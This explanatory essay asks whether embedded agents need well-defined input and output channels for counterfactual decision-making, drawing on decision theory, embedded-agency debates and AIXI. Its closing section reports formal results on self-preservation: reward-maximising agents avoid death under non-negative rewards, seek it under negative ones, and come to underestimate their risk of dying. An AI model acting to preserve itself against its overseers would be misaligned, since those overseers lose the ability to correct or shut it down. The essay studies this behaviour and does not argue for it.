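# Must an agent's degrees of freedom be well defined for its counterfactual reasoning to make sense?

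## What is a degree of freedom, and what does an agent compare when it decides?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions for their effects, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a chess program. In most versions of the theory, the agent compares what would happen if it took each of the actions it is considering, and chooses whichever comes out best. Philosophers call this reasoning counterfactual because the agent will take at most one of those actions.

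To compare what would follow from turning left and from turning right, an agent must apparently have both options, and it is natural to suppose that every agent has a definite set of options. In *Decision Theory*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018) raised doubts about this for agents that are part of the world they act on. A commenter, Abe Dillon, objected that an agent's means of affecting the world must be well defined at some point, and another commenter, dxu, denied this. Their disagreement depends on a few terms that are less ordinary than they sound.

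### Degrees of freedom and options

A robot arm with two rigid links and two joints that turn independently has two degrees of freedom, because it takes two numbers, the joint angles, to fix the position of every point on the arm. Northwestern University's robotics lesson *2.1. Degrees of Freedom of a Rigid Body* defines the degrees of freedom as the smallest number of real numbers needed to represent the robot's configuration. The count includes only coordinates that can vary independently. Three points on a rigid body (not all in a line) have nine coordinates between them, but the body has only six degrees of freedom because the fixed distances between the points impose three constraints. Similarly, if a rod forced the arm's second joint to follow the first, the arm would have one degree of freedom, though both joints would still move.

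An unpowered arm with two mechanical degrees of freedom still has both, even though nothing controls them. For agents the term has to be narrower. An agent's degree of freedom is one independent way in which its actions can vary. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, take a similar usage from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In their example, Mr Jones can turn on his garden sprinkler or leave it off, and they model his decision as a random variable with those two values. The decision can be caused and predictable, as long as there is some sense in which it could go either way. Much of the later argument is about what that sense is.

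A degree of freedom is a dimension along which an agent's behaviour varies. An option is one setting of all these dimensions, and the agent compares options when it decides. If each of the arm's two motors accepts three commands (back, hold, forward), its controller has two degrees of freedom and 3 × 3 = 9 options. If a single command drives both joints, only three options remain.

### Channels and boundaries

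Anyone who models an agent has to specify how it connects to its environment, usually through a fixed set of input and output (I/O) channels, the signals through which the agent observes and affects that environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), the agent and its environment exchange three signals. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action from the set available in that state. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and a new state. For a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, an action might set the voltage of each joint's motor, and a state might record how far each joint has turned and how fast it is moving.

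In this model, the agent sets the voltages, and the environment, which includes the arm's motors and linkages as well as gravity, determines where the gripper ends up. The model therefore draws the boundary between agent and environment somewhere inside the robot's body. The chapter's general rule is that whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's "absolute control, not of its knowledge", so the motors are part of the environment even if the agent knows exactly how they respond.

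### What the choice formula needs

With a set of options A in hand, the standard picture of choice fits on one line:

a* = arg max f(a), for a in A

Here f gives every option a value, and "arg max" returns the option with the highest value. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) says this is roughly what decision theory and artificial intelligence try to compute, and notes that it tends to assume we can disentangle things enough to see outcomes as a function of actions.

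A small case shows what f has to contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that if he is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too, so he had better not study. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to him and that studying costs 2. His mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed while he switches from one option to the other. If the chance is 0.9 when he studies and 0.4 when he does not, then

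f(study) = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7

f(do not study) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

and he should study. In general f(a) is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P_a(o) × u(o), where u(o) is the utility of the outcome (how much the agent values it) and P_a(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes option a. Economists and philosophers call this sum expected utility. It needs a separate set of probabilities for each option.

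The 0.4 is hard to check because the student studies after doing the calculation, and nothing that happens afterwards will show him directly what would have happened if he hadn't. An action counterfactual is a claim about what would happen if the agent took a given option, including one it will not take, and the formula uses one for each option. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a procedure in which the agent, for each action, modifies her model of the world into a model of what the world would look like if she took that action. This procedure doesn't specify which parts of the model she should change.

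### Evidence or causes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an option by the outcomes an agent should expect on learning that it takes that option. It sets P_a(o) equal to the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is P(o and a) divided by P(a). Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an option by the outcomes that taking it would cause, and sets P_a(o) equal to P(o | do(a)). The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation and means setting the action from outside instead of observing it.

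*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises evidential decision theory (EDT) as picking the action with the best news value, and causal decision theory (CDT) as picking the action with the best causal effect. It also describes how one could estimate the probabilities each theory uses. For EDT, it is enough to watch similar agents face the same decision and record what they do and what they get. For CDT, one would run a randomised trial that assigns actions to such agents by chance. The experimenter would have to make the assignments from outside the system, so that nothing inside it could have foreseen them.

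The two theories agree about the student, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. They disagree when the action and the outcome share a cause. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give the example of a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Half the population carries it. If handed a kitten, 80% of infected people will pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting the kitten is worth 1, having the parasite is worth −10, and petting does not cause infection. Should a person who is handed a kitten pet it?

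A causal graph of the case has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Infection has an arrow to petting, and both have arrows to the final outcome. EDT leaves all the arrows in place, so petting counts as evidence of infection and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. CDT deletes the arrow from infection to petting, so the probability of infection stays at 0.5 whatever she does.

| Option | P(parasite) in EDT | Value in EDT | P(parasite) in CDT | Value in CDT |
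|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | 0.8 | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Leave it alone | 0.2 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

EDT recommends leaving the kitten alone, while CDT recommends petting it. Everitt and colleagues think CDT is right in this case, but they think other cases count against it and conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

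Both theories start from the same pair of options, and neither explains where the pair came from. Each also restricts how the agent's model can represent the action. EDT divides by P(a), so the model must give the action a nonzero probability; Everitt and colleagues stipulate that it does so for every action. CDT needs a causal graph in which the action is already a separate variable with arrows that can be cut. Someone must have separated the action from the rest of the world before the calculation begins.

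### Alexei and Emmy

How hard that is depends on whether the agent is outside the world it is reasoning about or part of it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. The game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels, and he can hold all of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he does not exist in the game. To choose well, he goes through the possible inputs and finds the one that leads to the most reward, which is almost exactly what the arg max formula describes.

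Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, so she has no function to feed inputs into. Her action is one more fact about that world, and she will take only one. Demski and Garrabrant say it is therefore unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest.

They call agents like Alexei dualistic: such an agent stands outside its environment and touches it only through fixed channels. (AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is their main example from the technical literature.) Agents like Emmy are embedded, meaning that they are part of the environment they act on. Demski and Garrabrant give embedded agents four features:

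- they do not have well-defined I/O channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- their parts are similar to the parts of the environment.

These features are connected. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, and Demski and Garrabrant think that copies would destroy any well-defined channels. Some recent formal work makes the environment larger than the agent by construction. In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), the environment is a process that evolves step by step and simulates the agent, an automaton, within a finite portion of its own state. The environment therefore necessarily has more capacity than any agent it contains.

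The person with the kitten is closer to Emmy than to Alexei, because she selects her action but it is also a symptom of a condition she may have. Everitt and colleagues describe embedded agents' actions in general as both means of influencing the environment and evidence about it. They note that in a dualistic model it is usually clear what P_a should be. If nothing hidden in the game influences which button Alexei presses, his choice is not evidence about anything hidden, and each button has the same value under EDT as under CDT.

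### Four meanings of "well defined"

The first item on Demski and Garrabrant's list could mean several things. Suppose a player's game has exactly two buttons, A and B. The screen shows both, both work, each has a fixed effect, and nothing else counts as a move under the rules. Each of these four conditions makes her options well defined in a different sense, and any one can fail while the others hold.

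| Sense | What it requires | A case in which only this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | The set of options is given. | A text-adventure game accepts a fixed vocabulary of typed commands, each with a programmed effect, but the player has no list and must think of the commands herself. |
| Performable | The agent would carry out each option if it decided to. | The screen still shows A and B, and the program still fixes what B would do, but button B has jammed and will not go down. |
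| Determinate | For each option there is a definite outcome, or definite probabilities of outcomes. | Both buttons work, but B hands the next move to a stranger, and nothing fixes what she would do or even how likely she would be to do it. |
| Unique | Only one way of drawing the boundary and the options is correct. | A driver can count her actions as movements of the wheel and pedals or as choices of where to go, and can carry out and foresee the results of either, but nothing makes one list the right one. |

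An agent in Emmy's position runs into all four. On the first, the text version of the 2018 post, on the blog of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), notes that a realistic embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so it cannot have considered all of them beforehand. On whether an agent does what it decides, Everitt and colleagues point out that an environment that contains the agent may modify the agent's algorithm, and the agent may then take actions other than the ones it planned.

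The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who could flip a coin but does not. It may be false or indeterminate that she would have got heads, and likewise for tails. She can still compare her options, because a definite probability of one half is enough. A harder case is an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and is already certain that she will press A. She gives B probability zero, so the probability of any outcome given B is 0/0, which is undefined. Causal decision theory (CDT) avoids this division if the causal graph is supplied.

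Uniqueness looks the weakest of the four, at least in practice. Textbooks disagree about where an agent ends and its environment begins. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts a person's muscles and skeleton in the environment, while *2.1 Agents and Environments*, from an AI textbook, treats an agent as a body and a controller. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that the choice of boundary can change key quantities, including the best policy.

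Whether an agent's degrees of freedom must be well defined may therefore depend on which sense is meant. The driver gets to work even though no single list of her actions is the correct one. But if nothing determined what would follow from turning the wheel, or even how probable each outcome would be, it is hard to see what reason she could have for turning it one way rather than the other.

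## Does being an agent mean controlling something definite?

Abe Dillon thought that being an agent does mean controlling something definite. *Decision Theory*, by Demski and Garrabrant, says that the arg max formula tends to assume we can see outcomes as a function of our actions, and that this assumption may fail for an agent like Emmy. In a comment on the paper around 2019, Dillon replied that this is hardly an assumption at all, because control over part of the environment is what makes something an agent.

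### The argument from control

Dillon's comment moves quickly and argues partly by rhetorical question. His main argument has roughly these steps:

1. An agent is, by definition, something that controls some of the degrees of freedom of its environment.
2. An agent with an objective models its environment in order to find out how its actions change it.
3. Such a model has to represent outcomes as a function of actions.
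4. Seeing outcomes as a function of actions is therefore essential to agency, and not an optional assumption.
5. A function of actions needs a definite set of actions to apply to.
6. So "at some point, the I/O channels must be well defined".

Dillon defends the definition by saying that if an agent's actions made no difference to the environment, it could never bring the environment closer to any objective. He allows that a plain function may be too simple to describe how actions lead to outcomes, and that this may require a Turing machine (a mathematical model of a computer program). But AIXI, the theory Demski and Garrabrant were criticising, already uses Turing machines for this.

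Dillon never states step 5, though he needs something like it to reach his conclusion. The step is plausible enough, since a mathematical function has a domain, the set of things it applies to, and without one arg max has nothing to search.

Dillon finds the domain by working inwards. You can't lift a box, he says; you can only change the position of your arms. Perhaps you can't do that either, and can only change the electric potential on some motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive the muscles. If you go on like this for long enough, you will arrive at a finite and clearly defined set of actions. He concludes that, for all practical purposes, the agent is the degrees of freedom it controls. It can only change its own state, but because that state is part of the environment's state, doing so also changes the environment.

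### Pins, virtual machines and gases

Dillon argues that working inwards ends somewhere, since a processor has a definite number of pins (the metal contacts that carry its signals) and a human has a definite number of motor neurons. Pins and neurons may not be the right level at which to describe an action, but some agents clearly do have output parts that one can count.

His next example concerns embedding. Demski and Garrabrant had written that it becomes less clear how to consider alternative actions once the model of the agent is part of the model of the environment. Dillon asks whether using Microsoft Paint is fundamentally different when Windows runs on a Linux computer in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one.

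It doesn't, so a system can keep its inputs and outputs when a larger system of the same kind contains it. But programmers built those inputs and outputs on purpose. The host software passes keystrokes to the simulated computer, collects its pixels, and is designed to isolate it from everything else. The person drawing in Paint also sits outside both systems, in Alexei's position. The example shows that an embedded system can have clean inputs and outputs if somebody builds and maintains them, which is less than Dillon needs to show.

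In his second comment, Dillon defends idealised models in general, arguing that a model can be false in detail and still solve real problems. His example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount n of a gas (R is a constant). The law treats the molecules as points that do not attract one another, and no real gas obeys it exactly, but engineers use it every day.

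This example is slightly awkward for him because, if channels are like ideal gases, an agent can manage with a model that treats its channels as well defined, whether or not they are.

### What dxu denied

dxu quoted Dillon's conclusion and called it untrue, because the laws of physics make no reference to inputs, outputs or agents. (Whether such laws leave room for options at all is a separate problem.) What people call a computer's output channel is an arrangement of matter and energy like any other, and nothing in nature labels it "output".

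dxu thinks this matters in practice because hardware can break and other agents can inspect it. An agent that models itself as touching the world only through fixed channels has no way to represent the destruction of its hardware as its own destruction. It also ignores whatever escapes by other routes, such as the heat that its computations give off. dxu's example throughout is AIXI, whose blind spots need a longer treatment.

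In reply, Dillon agreed that agents do not exist at the level of particles and waves, and called the concept of an agent an abstraction. He used "channel" to mean only that an agent collects information from its environment or imprints information on it, whether through ant pheromones or smoke signals. He argued that an agent must to some extent trust its own operation, even though it could be damaged. An agent that tried to model every way it could malfunction would also have to model how a malfunction could distort that modelling, and so on without end. He added that a human head gives off about 30 watts of heat, but nobody takes this into account when planning.

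dxu accepted the point about endless modelling as far as it went, and accepted that waste heat hardly matters for humans. But humans understand what it means to die and keep their bodies out of danger, which doesn't require them to model every possible malfunction. Heat might also matter more to advanced agents on powerful hardware, if other advanced agents nearby can draw conclusions from it.

Dillon and dxu now agree that channels are an abstraction. Dillon infers that they are as legitimate as any other useful abstraction, and that an agent cannot decide without them. dxu infers that they will break down in some circumstances. Both inferences could be right. Engineers trust the ideal gas law at low pressure but not when a gas is close to condensing, where the attraction between molecules matters. They can tell which case they are in because they can measure pressure and temperature without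 relying on the law. To be as cautious about its own channels, an agent would need a way to notice when they fail, so it would have to represent its hardware as one more object in the world.

Dillon's broad definition of a channel also creates a problem for him, because it makes the heat from a processor an output. The heat can carry information about the processor's computations into the room, though it does not leave through any signal pin. The channels therefore can't be counted by counting the pins, and that count was what made them look definite.

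In his second comment, Dillon asks how an agent could decide anything if its agency were completely undefined. dxu doesn't answer, treating the question as a repetition of earlier points. It deserved an answer, but agency can also fall between well defined and completely undefined. For example, a person's control over her hands can be clear enough for nearly every decision she makes but unclear when her fingers are going numb.

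They also use "counterfactual" differently. Dillon doubts that counterfactuals are much use, and his examples are thoughts about the past, such as that he should have taken another route to work, or that Hitler would never have risen to power if Eric the Red had not sailed to the New World. He asks why an embedded agent can't just run a tree search beforehand, like any other agent. A tree search works through possible sequences of actions, as a chess program does with moves. Each branch represents what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way, which is an action counterfactual. Dillon's alternative therefore relies on the counterfactuals he wants to do without, and it leaves open how an embedded agent should work out what would happen on each branch.

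### A hole in the shape of the agent

Demski and Garrabrant have a deeper reason for doubt than damaged hardware. In *Embedded Agency* (under "Viewing the problem from outside"), they observe that examples of correct counterfactual reasoning don't seem hard to write down, as long as one is looking at a decision problem from outside.

Their main example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. They write the problem as two short programs. A is the agent, and outputs 5 or 10. U is the universe, and outputs whatever A outputs. Anyone who reads the two programs can suppose that A outputs 5 and see that U outputs 5, then suppose that A outputs 10 and see that U outputs 10, and conclude that A should output 10.

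A reader who does this replaces one agent with another and leaves the rest of the universe alone. This is possible only because someone has already divided the universe into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. Demski and Garrabrant say that making this division is most of the work of solving the problem. The agent itself cannot solve the problem this way, because from its position, its functional relationship with the environment "isn't an observable fact".

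Garrabrant gives a small mathematical version in the discussion under the 2018 post. Suppose that an agent takes the $10 with probability p and otherwise takes the $5. It proves that p = 1/2 and that its expected payoff U is 7.5. Has it thereby proved that U is the constant function 7.5? Its two results fit that function, but they fit others just as well:

| Possible function | Payoff at p = 1/2 | What it recommends |
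|---|---|---|
| U(p) = 5 + 5p | 7.5 | Take the $10 |
| U(p) = 7.5 | 7.5 | Either |
| U(p) = 10 − 5p | 7.5 | Take the $5 |

To choose between these functions, the agent would need to know the payoff at some other value of p, but p has only one value. Garrabrant concludes that the function is undefined unless the agent can divide up the universe in a way that lets it replace its action with others and see what happens.

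This weakens the link between control and the function Dillon wants. Dillon is right that the agent needs such a function to decide. But although the agent does, in any ordinary sense, control which bill it takes, it can't tell from the facts it has proved about itself which function describes its situation.

Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there is no right function and each agent invents its own. They concede that there may be no correct counterfactuals, and that we may be fooling ourselves by the way we set up decision problems. But they argue that calling counterfactuals subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents in the real world do something in order to decide, and humans have no trouble taking the $10. Dillon starts from the same fact and infers that such agents must have well-defined channels, while Demski and Garrabrant infer only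 that these agents are doing something we do not yet understand.

### Control in reinforcement learning

Like Dillon, Sutton and Barto (2018) tie agency to control. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook that contains *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they place the boundary between agent and environment at the limit of the agent's control, and they apply this rule even to rewards. A robot or an animal presumably computes its rewards inside its own body, but they count the computation as part of the environment because it defines the agent's task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

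The rule cannot determine a boundary by itself, though, because one must already know which thing is the agent to find out what it cannot change arbitrarily. Sutton and Barto settle this by choosing a task. In practice, they say, selecting particular states, actions and rewards determines the boundary, which can lie in different places for different purposes. A complicated robot may contain several agents at once, each with its own boundary, and a high-level agent's decisions may be part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

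In one of their examples, an agent runs a bioreactor, a large vat of nutrients and bacteria that makes useful chemicals. Its actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, which it passes to lower-level control systems that run the heaters and motors. An engineer could just as well treat one of those control systems as the agent. The target temperature would then be part of that system's environment, since the system has to accept whatever target it receives.

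In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, the list of actions leaves out something the agent can do. A robot that collects empty cans can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its base to recharge. When its battery is high, Sutton and Barto leave "recharge" off the list, because recharging would always be foolish then. The robot could still drive back to its base, so the set of actions in their model doesn't include everything the robot controls.

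The driver who can count her actions in more than one way comes from an exercise in the same chapter, and the exercise bears directly on Dillon's habit of working inwards. Sutton and Barto add tyre torques and muscle twitches to the list. They ask whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one level or whether the choice is free, and leave the question to the reader.

### Dennett on control

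The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued from *Elbow Room* (1984) onwards that free will is an evolved ability to anticipate outcomes and control things accordingly. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019), he explains control using the example of a drone. A drone can move and turn in several independent ways, and he calls each of these degrees of freedom "an opportunity for – or a need for – control". The remote control must have a button, knob or joystick for each one the operator is to control, and any without one are out of control.

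In Dennett's account, degrees of freedom exist before anyone controls them, so an agent may have more or less control over them. For Dillon, an agent consists of the degrees of freedom it controls, so it has none that it fails to control.

Even for a drone, it is not obvious which quantities to count as under the pilot's control. A typical drone with four rotors has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation, but the pilot has only four independent controls. At any instant, she controls the total thrust and the turning force around each of three axes, so she cannot push the drone sideways without tilting it. Over several seconds, however, she can bring it to any position and point it in any compass direction, which means she controls a different set of four quantities: three position coordinates and a heading.

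Dennett also distinguishes control from causation, using ballistic trajectories as an example. A gunner causes a shell's flight but cannot steer the shell once it has left the barrel. Dennett describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, and thinks that protecting it requires privacy, since others who can follow an agent's thinking may turn the agent into a puppet. This is close to dxu's worry about an adversary who inspects an agent's hardware. If they are right, whether an agent is in control depends partly on what other agents know about it, so we cannot determine this just by counting its pins or motor neurons.

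Dennett's abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018* (2018) states that humans have many more degrees of freedom than other living things, and that the problem of controlling them all is "never really solved". At every moment a person must decide what to think about as well as what to do. Dennett holds that shifting coalitions of neural circuits compete to settle this, with no "Boss Neuron" in charge. On that view, a complete list of someone's motor neurons would show where her actions leave the nervous system, but would not identify a single controller behind them.

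### From controlling something to controlling one thing

Even if Dillon is right that every agent controls something, it doesn't follow that there is one definite set of things it controls. His premise supports only the claim that, under every good description of an agent, there is some set of things it controls. That set could differ between descriptions, just as travellers can all have destinations without having the same one. To get a definite set of channels, he needs the set to be the same under every good description.

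MacDermott and colleagues require an agent to have options and to influence something, much as Dillon does, but they treat agency as relative to the variables in a model. If Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass. He could still walk around his garden, so he would have agency in a model that included his walking. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the stronger claim that in some cases one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another plausible choice reveals none. This claim draws on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues on how to discover agents in causal models.

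Even a model that included every variable would not determine which of them to treat as Mr Jones's options and which as the results. It would contain his motor neurons, his legs and his position in the garden, all of which vary with what he decides, so he controls all of them in some sense. This is a problem for anyone who defends Dillon by saying that only the models differ, since Mr Jones has the same body and the same broken sprinkler in each, and that a complete model would settle what he controls.

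The choice can also affect the quantities an agent uses to decide. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers learning systems that process their observations before using them. One can treat this processing as part of the agent or the environment. The problem is the same either way, but its value functions, which give the expected reward from each state, depend on this choice.

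An agent also does not have to know what it controls. A guest in a hotel room with a row of unlabelled switches controls several lights before she knows which ones. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta (2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding grow. At first, the guest observes the bathroom light coming on. Turning it on becomes an action she can compare with other options only once she learns which switch works it.

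The guest example also shows a circularity in starting from control. Saying that she controls the bathroom light presumably means that it would come on if she chose to turn it on, and would stay off if she chose to leave it off. Those are action counterfactuals, and only one of them describes what she will actually do. If this is what control means, control cannot explain what makes action counterfactuals true, because the explanation of control already uses them. Dillon could avoid the circle by treating control as basic, but he would then have to say how an agent can tell what it controls without asking what would happen if it acted differently.

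### How much the argument establishes

The argument works best for performable options. If an agent controls a degree of freedom, there are at least two settings of it that the agent would bring about if it decided to, which is nearly what "control" means. This holds only while the control lasts. An agent whose hardware has just failed may keep comparing options it can no longer carry out.

Dillon's argument partly supports the claim that outcomes must be determinate. An agent that chooses by comparing consequences has to assign each option an outcome, or at least probabilities of outcomes, and Dillon gives a good reason to think that this is the purpose of models of the world. But Garrabrant's example shows that an agent can know its own action and its payoff without having any basis for comparing its options. Dillon has shown that the agent needs determinate counterfactuals in its model,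 which leaves open whether anything outside the model makes them correct.

Each run of the arg max formula needs a set of options to search, but the argument does not require that anyone fixed this set in advance or that it contains everything the agent could do. The hotel guest's set grows as she tries the switches, and the designers of the can-collecting robot left a pointless trip out of its set.

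The argument doesn't show that an agent has only one correct set of possible actions. One engineer can describe controlling the bioreactor as choosing target temperatures, and another as choosing currents through the heating elements. Each description gives a definite set of actions, and neither engineer has to show that the other's is wrong.

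## What does an agent with fixed input and output channels fail to see?

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, the ideal learner that dxu kept returning to. No computer can run it, but its definition is short and fully explicit, so we can check what it can represent.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. In each cycle t the agent outputs an action a_t from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r_t. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It therefore considers every environment that a program could simulate (strictly, every one whose probabilities a program can approximate from below) and gives simpler ones more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the resulting mixture ξ in roughly this way:

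ξ(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e_1…e_t ‖ a_1…a_t)

The sum runs over the environments ν. The usual weight w(ν) is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. The actions, which the environment receives, are to the right of the double bar, and the percepts, which it produces, are to the left. Neither ν nor ξ assigns probabilities to the actions.

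If m is the last cycle of the agent's life, AIXI's choice in cycle t is

a_t = arg max Σ_{e_t} max_{a_t+1} Σ_{e_t+1} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)

Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum stands for a choice the agent will make later, after seeing the percepts up to that point.

Suppose that AIXI has two buttons, 0 and 1, and two cycles left, and that, for simplicity, only two environments are possible. "Echo", with weight 2/3, gives a reward equal to the number on the button pressed. "Flip", with weight 1/3, gives 1 for button 0 and nothing for button 1. The first reward will reveal which environment it is, so the agent can count on earning 1 in the second cycle.

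Press 1 first: 2/3 × (1 + 1) + 1/3 × (0 + 1) = 5/3

Press 0 first: 2/3 × (0 + 1) + 1/3 × (1 + 1) = 4/3

AIXI presses 1. To get the 4/3, it ran both programs on an input that it was never going to give them.

This is why AIXI's action counterfactuals are always defined. Unlike an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), AIXI never divides by the probability of an action, because its model contains no such probability. It also avoids the problem in Garrabrant's example, where the agent knew its action and its payoff but couldn't tell which function connected them. Each environment in AIXI's mixture is already a function from actions to percepts, and AIXI uses its experience to decide between these functions.

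### What the formula has no place for

Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a dualist that assumes its policy (its rule for choosing an action after any history) stays fixed whatever happens in the environment. The formula, with its double bar, confirms most of dxu's complaints about damaged hardware, side effects and adversaries, though AIXI can represent some of these things indirectly.

AIXI can represent some kinds of damage to its machinery. If a robot's arm breaks, some program in the mixture simulates an arm that ignores commands. But if a fault corrupts the part of the machine that chooses the commands, AIXI still plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step, because its formula takes a maximum over actions at each one. It can only represent the fault indirectly, as an environment that scrambles its outputs from then on.

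As for the side effects of computation, the environments in the mixture receive only the agent's actions, not how it computed them. If two machines emit the same actions but one runs hot from an hour of calculation, every program in the mixture responds to both in the same way. A program might still predict a power cut after certain histories. But the agent could not respond by calculating less, because it compares only outputs, and the amount it calculates is not an output.

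An environment may also contain someone who predicts the agent, as in Newcomb's problem. A program can mimic a perfect predictor by waiting for the action and then producing whatever the predictor would have prepared in advance. AIXI can therefore learn the payoffs, but it will treat them as effects of its action. This fails if AIXI sees the prediction before it acts. The program would then have to compute AIXI's choice in advance, which no program can do in general because AIXI is not computable.

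For the same reason, a world that contains a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the usual guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge to the truth does not apply there.

### Does AIXI-tl model itself?

Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXI-tl. People disagree about whether it models itself, but its definition answers much of the question.

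AIXI-tl chooses among candidate policies, which are programs at most l bits long that run for at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, every candidate outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXI-tl considers only candidates that it has proved never overestimate their reward, and it takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. An estimate is too high if it exceeds the candidate's expected reward under the same kind of mixture that AIXI uses, with actions as inputs.

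This procedure does not identify the machine that runs the search with any object in the environment. Unlike AIXI, AIXI-tl is computable, so a program in the mixture can contain an exact copy of it, which the agent could predict as it would predict a thermostat. But even if that machine were the agent's own hardware, the calculation would still treat the agent's action as free while a program computed the hardware's behaviour separately, so AIXI-tl has no way to represent that the machine is itself.

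The agent also can't simulate itself while it chooses, because it runs on the order of 2^l candidate programs for up to t steps each, and t steps are too few for any one of them to reproduce the whole search.

### Death as missing probability

One of dxu's complaints has a partial answer within AIXI's own mathematics. Some programs stop producing output, either because they halt or because they loop forever, and no algorithm can weed them all out in advance. AIXI's mixture has to include them, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. (Mathematicians call such a defective distribution a semimeasure.) Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

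L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, and the sum runs over all possible next percepts e. A policy chooses an action only after a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying in this sense has exactly the same value as entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The value is 0 because there are no more rewards to add after death, not because a designer chose it, and it stays at 0 when the designer changes the scale of all the other rewards.

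An example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows how much this matters. An agent can take action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but each time it takes action 2, it has a one-half chance of dying before the reward arrives. A reward in cycle t is multiplied by 2^−t. The second row of the table subtracts 3 from both rewards.

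| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Always action 2, if it were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −1 |

If action 2 were safe, the agent would prefer it on either scale. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change such a comparison. But when action 2 risks death, the agent avoids it on the first scale and takes it on the second, where the risk makes it more attractive than it would be if it were safe.

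Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but they concede that a suicidal agent would pose dangers of its own.

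AIXI, which has to learn its environment, grows more confident of surviving the longer it lives. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses, one in which every cycle carries a 10% risk of death and one in which the same world is perfectly safe. The probability of surviving ten cycles is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, under the risky hypothesis and 1 under the safe one, so if the agent survives them, the weight of the risky hypothesis falls from 50% to about 26%. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky hypothesis, and the agent will never observe it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying tends to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, even if the true risk does not.

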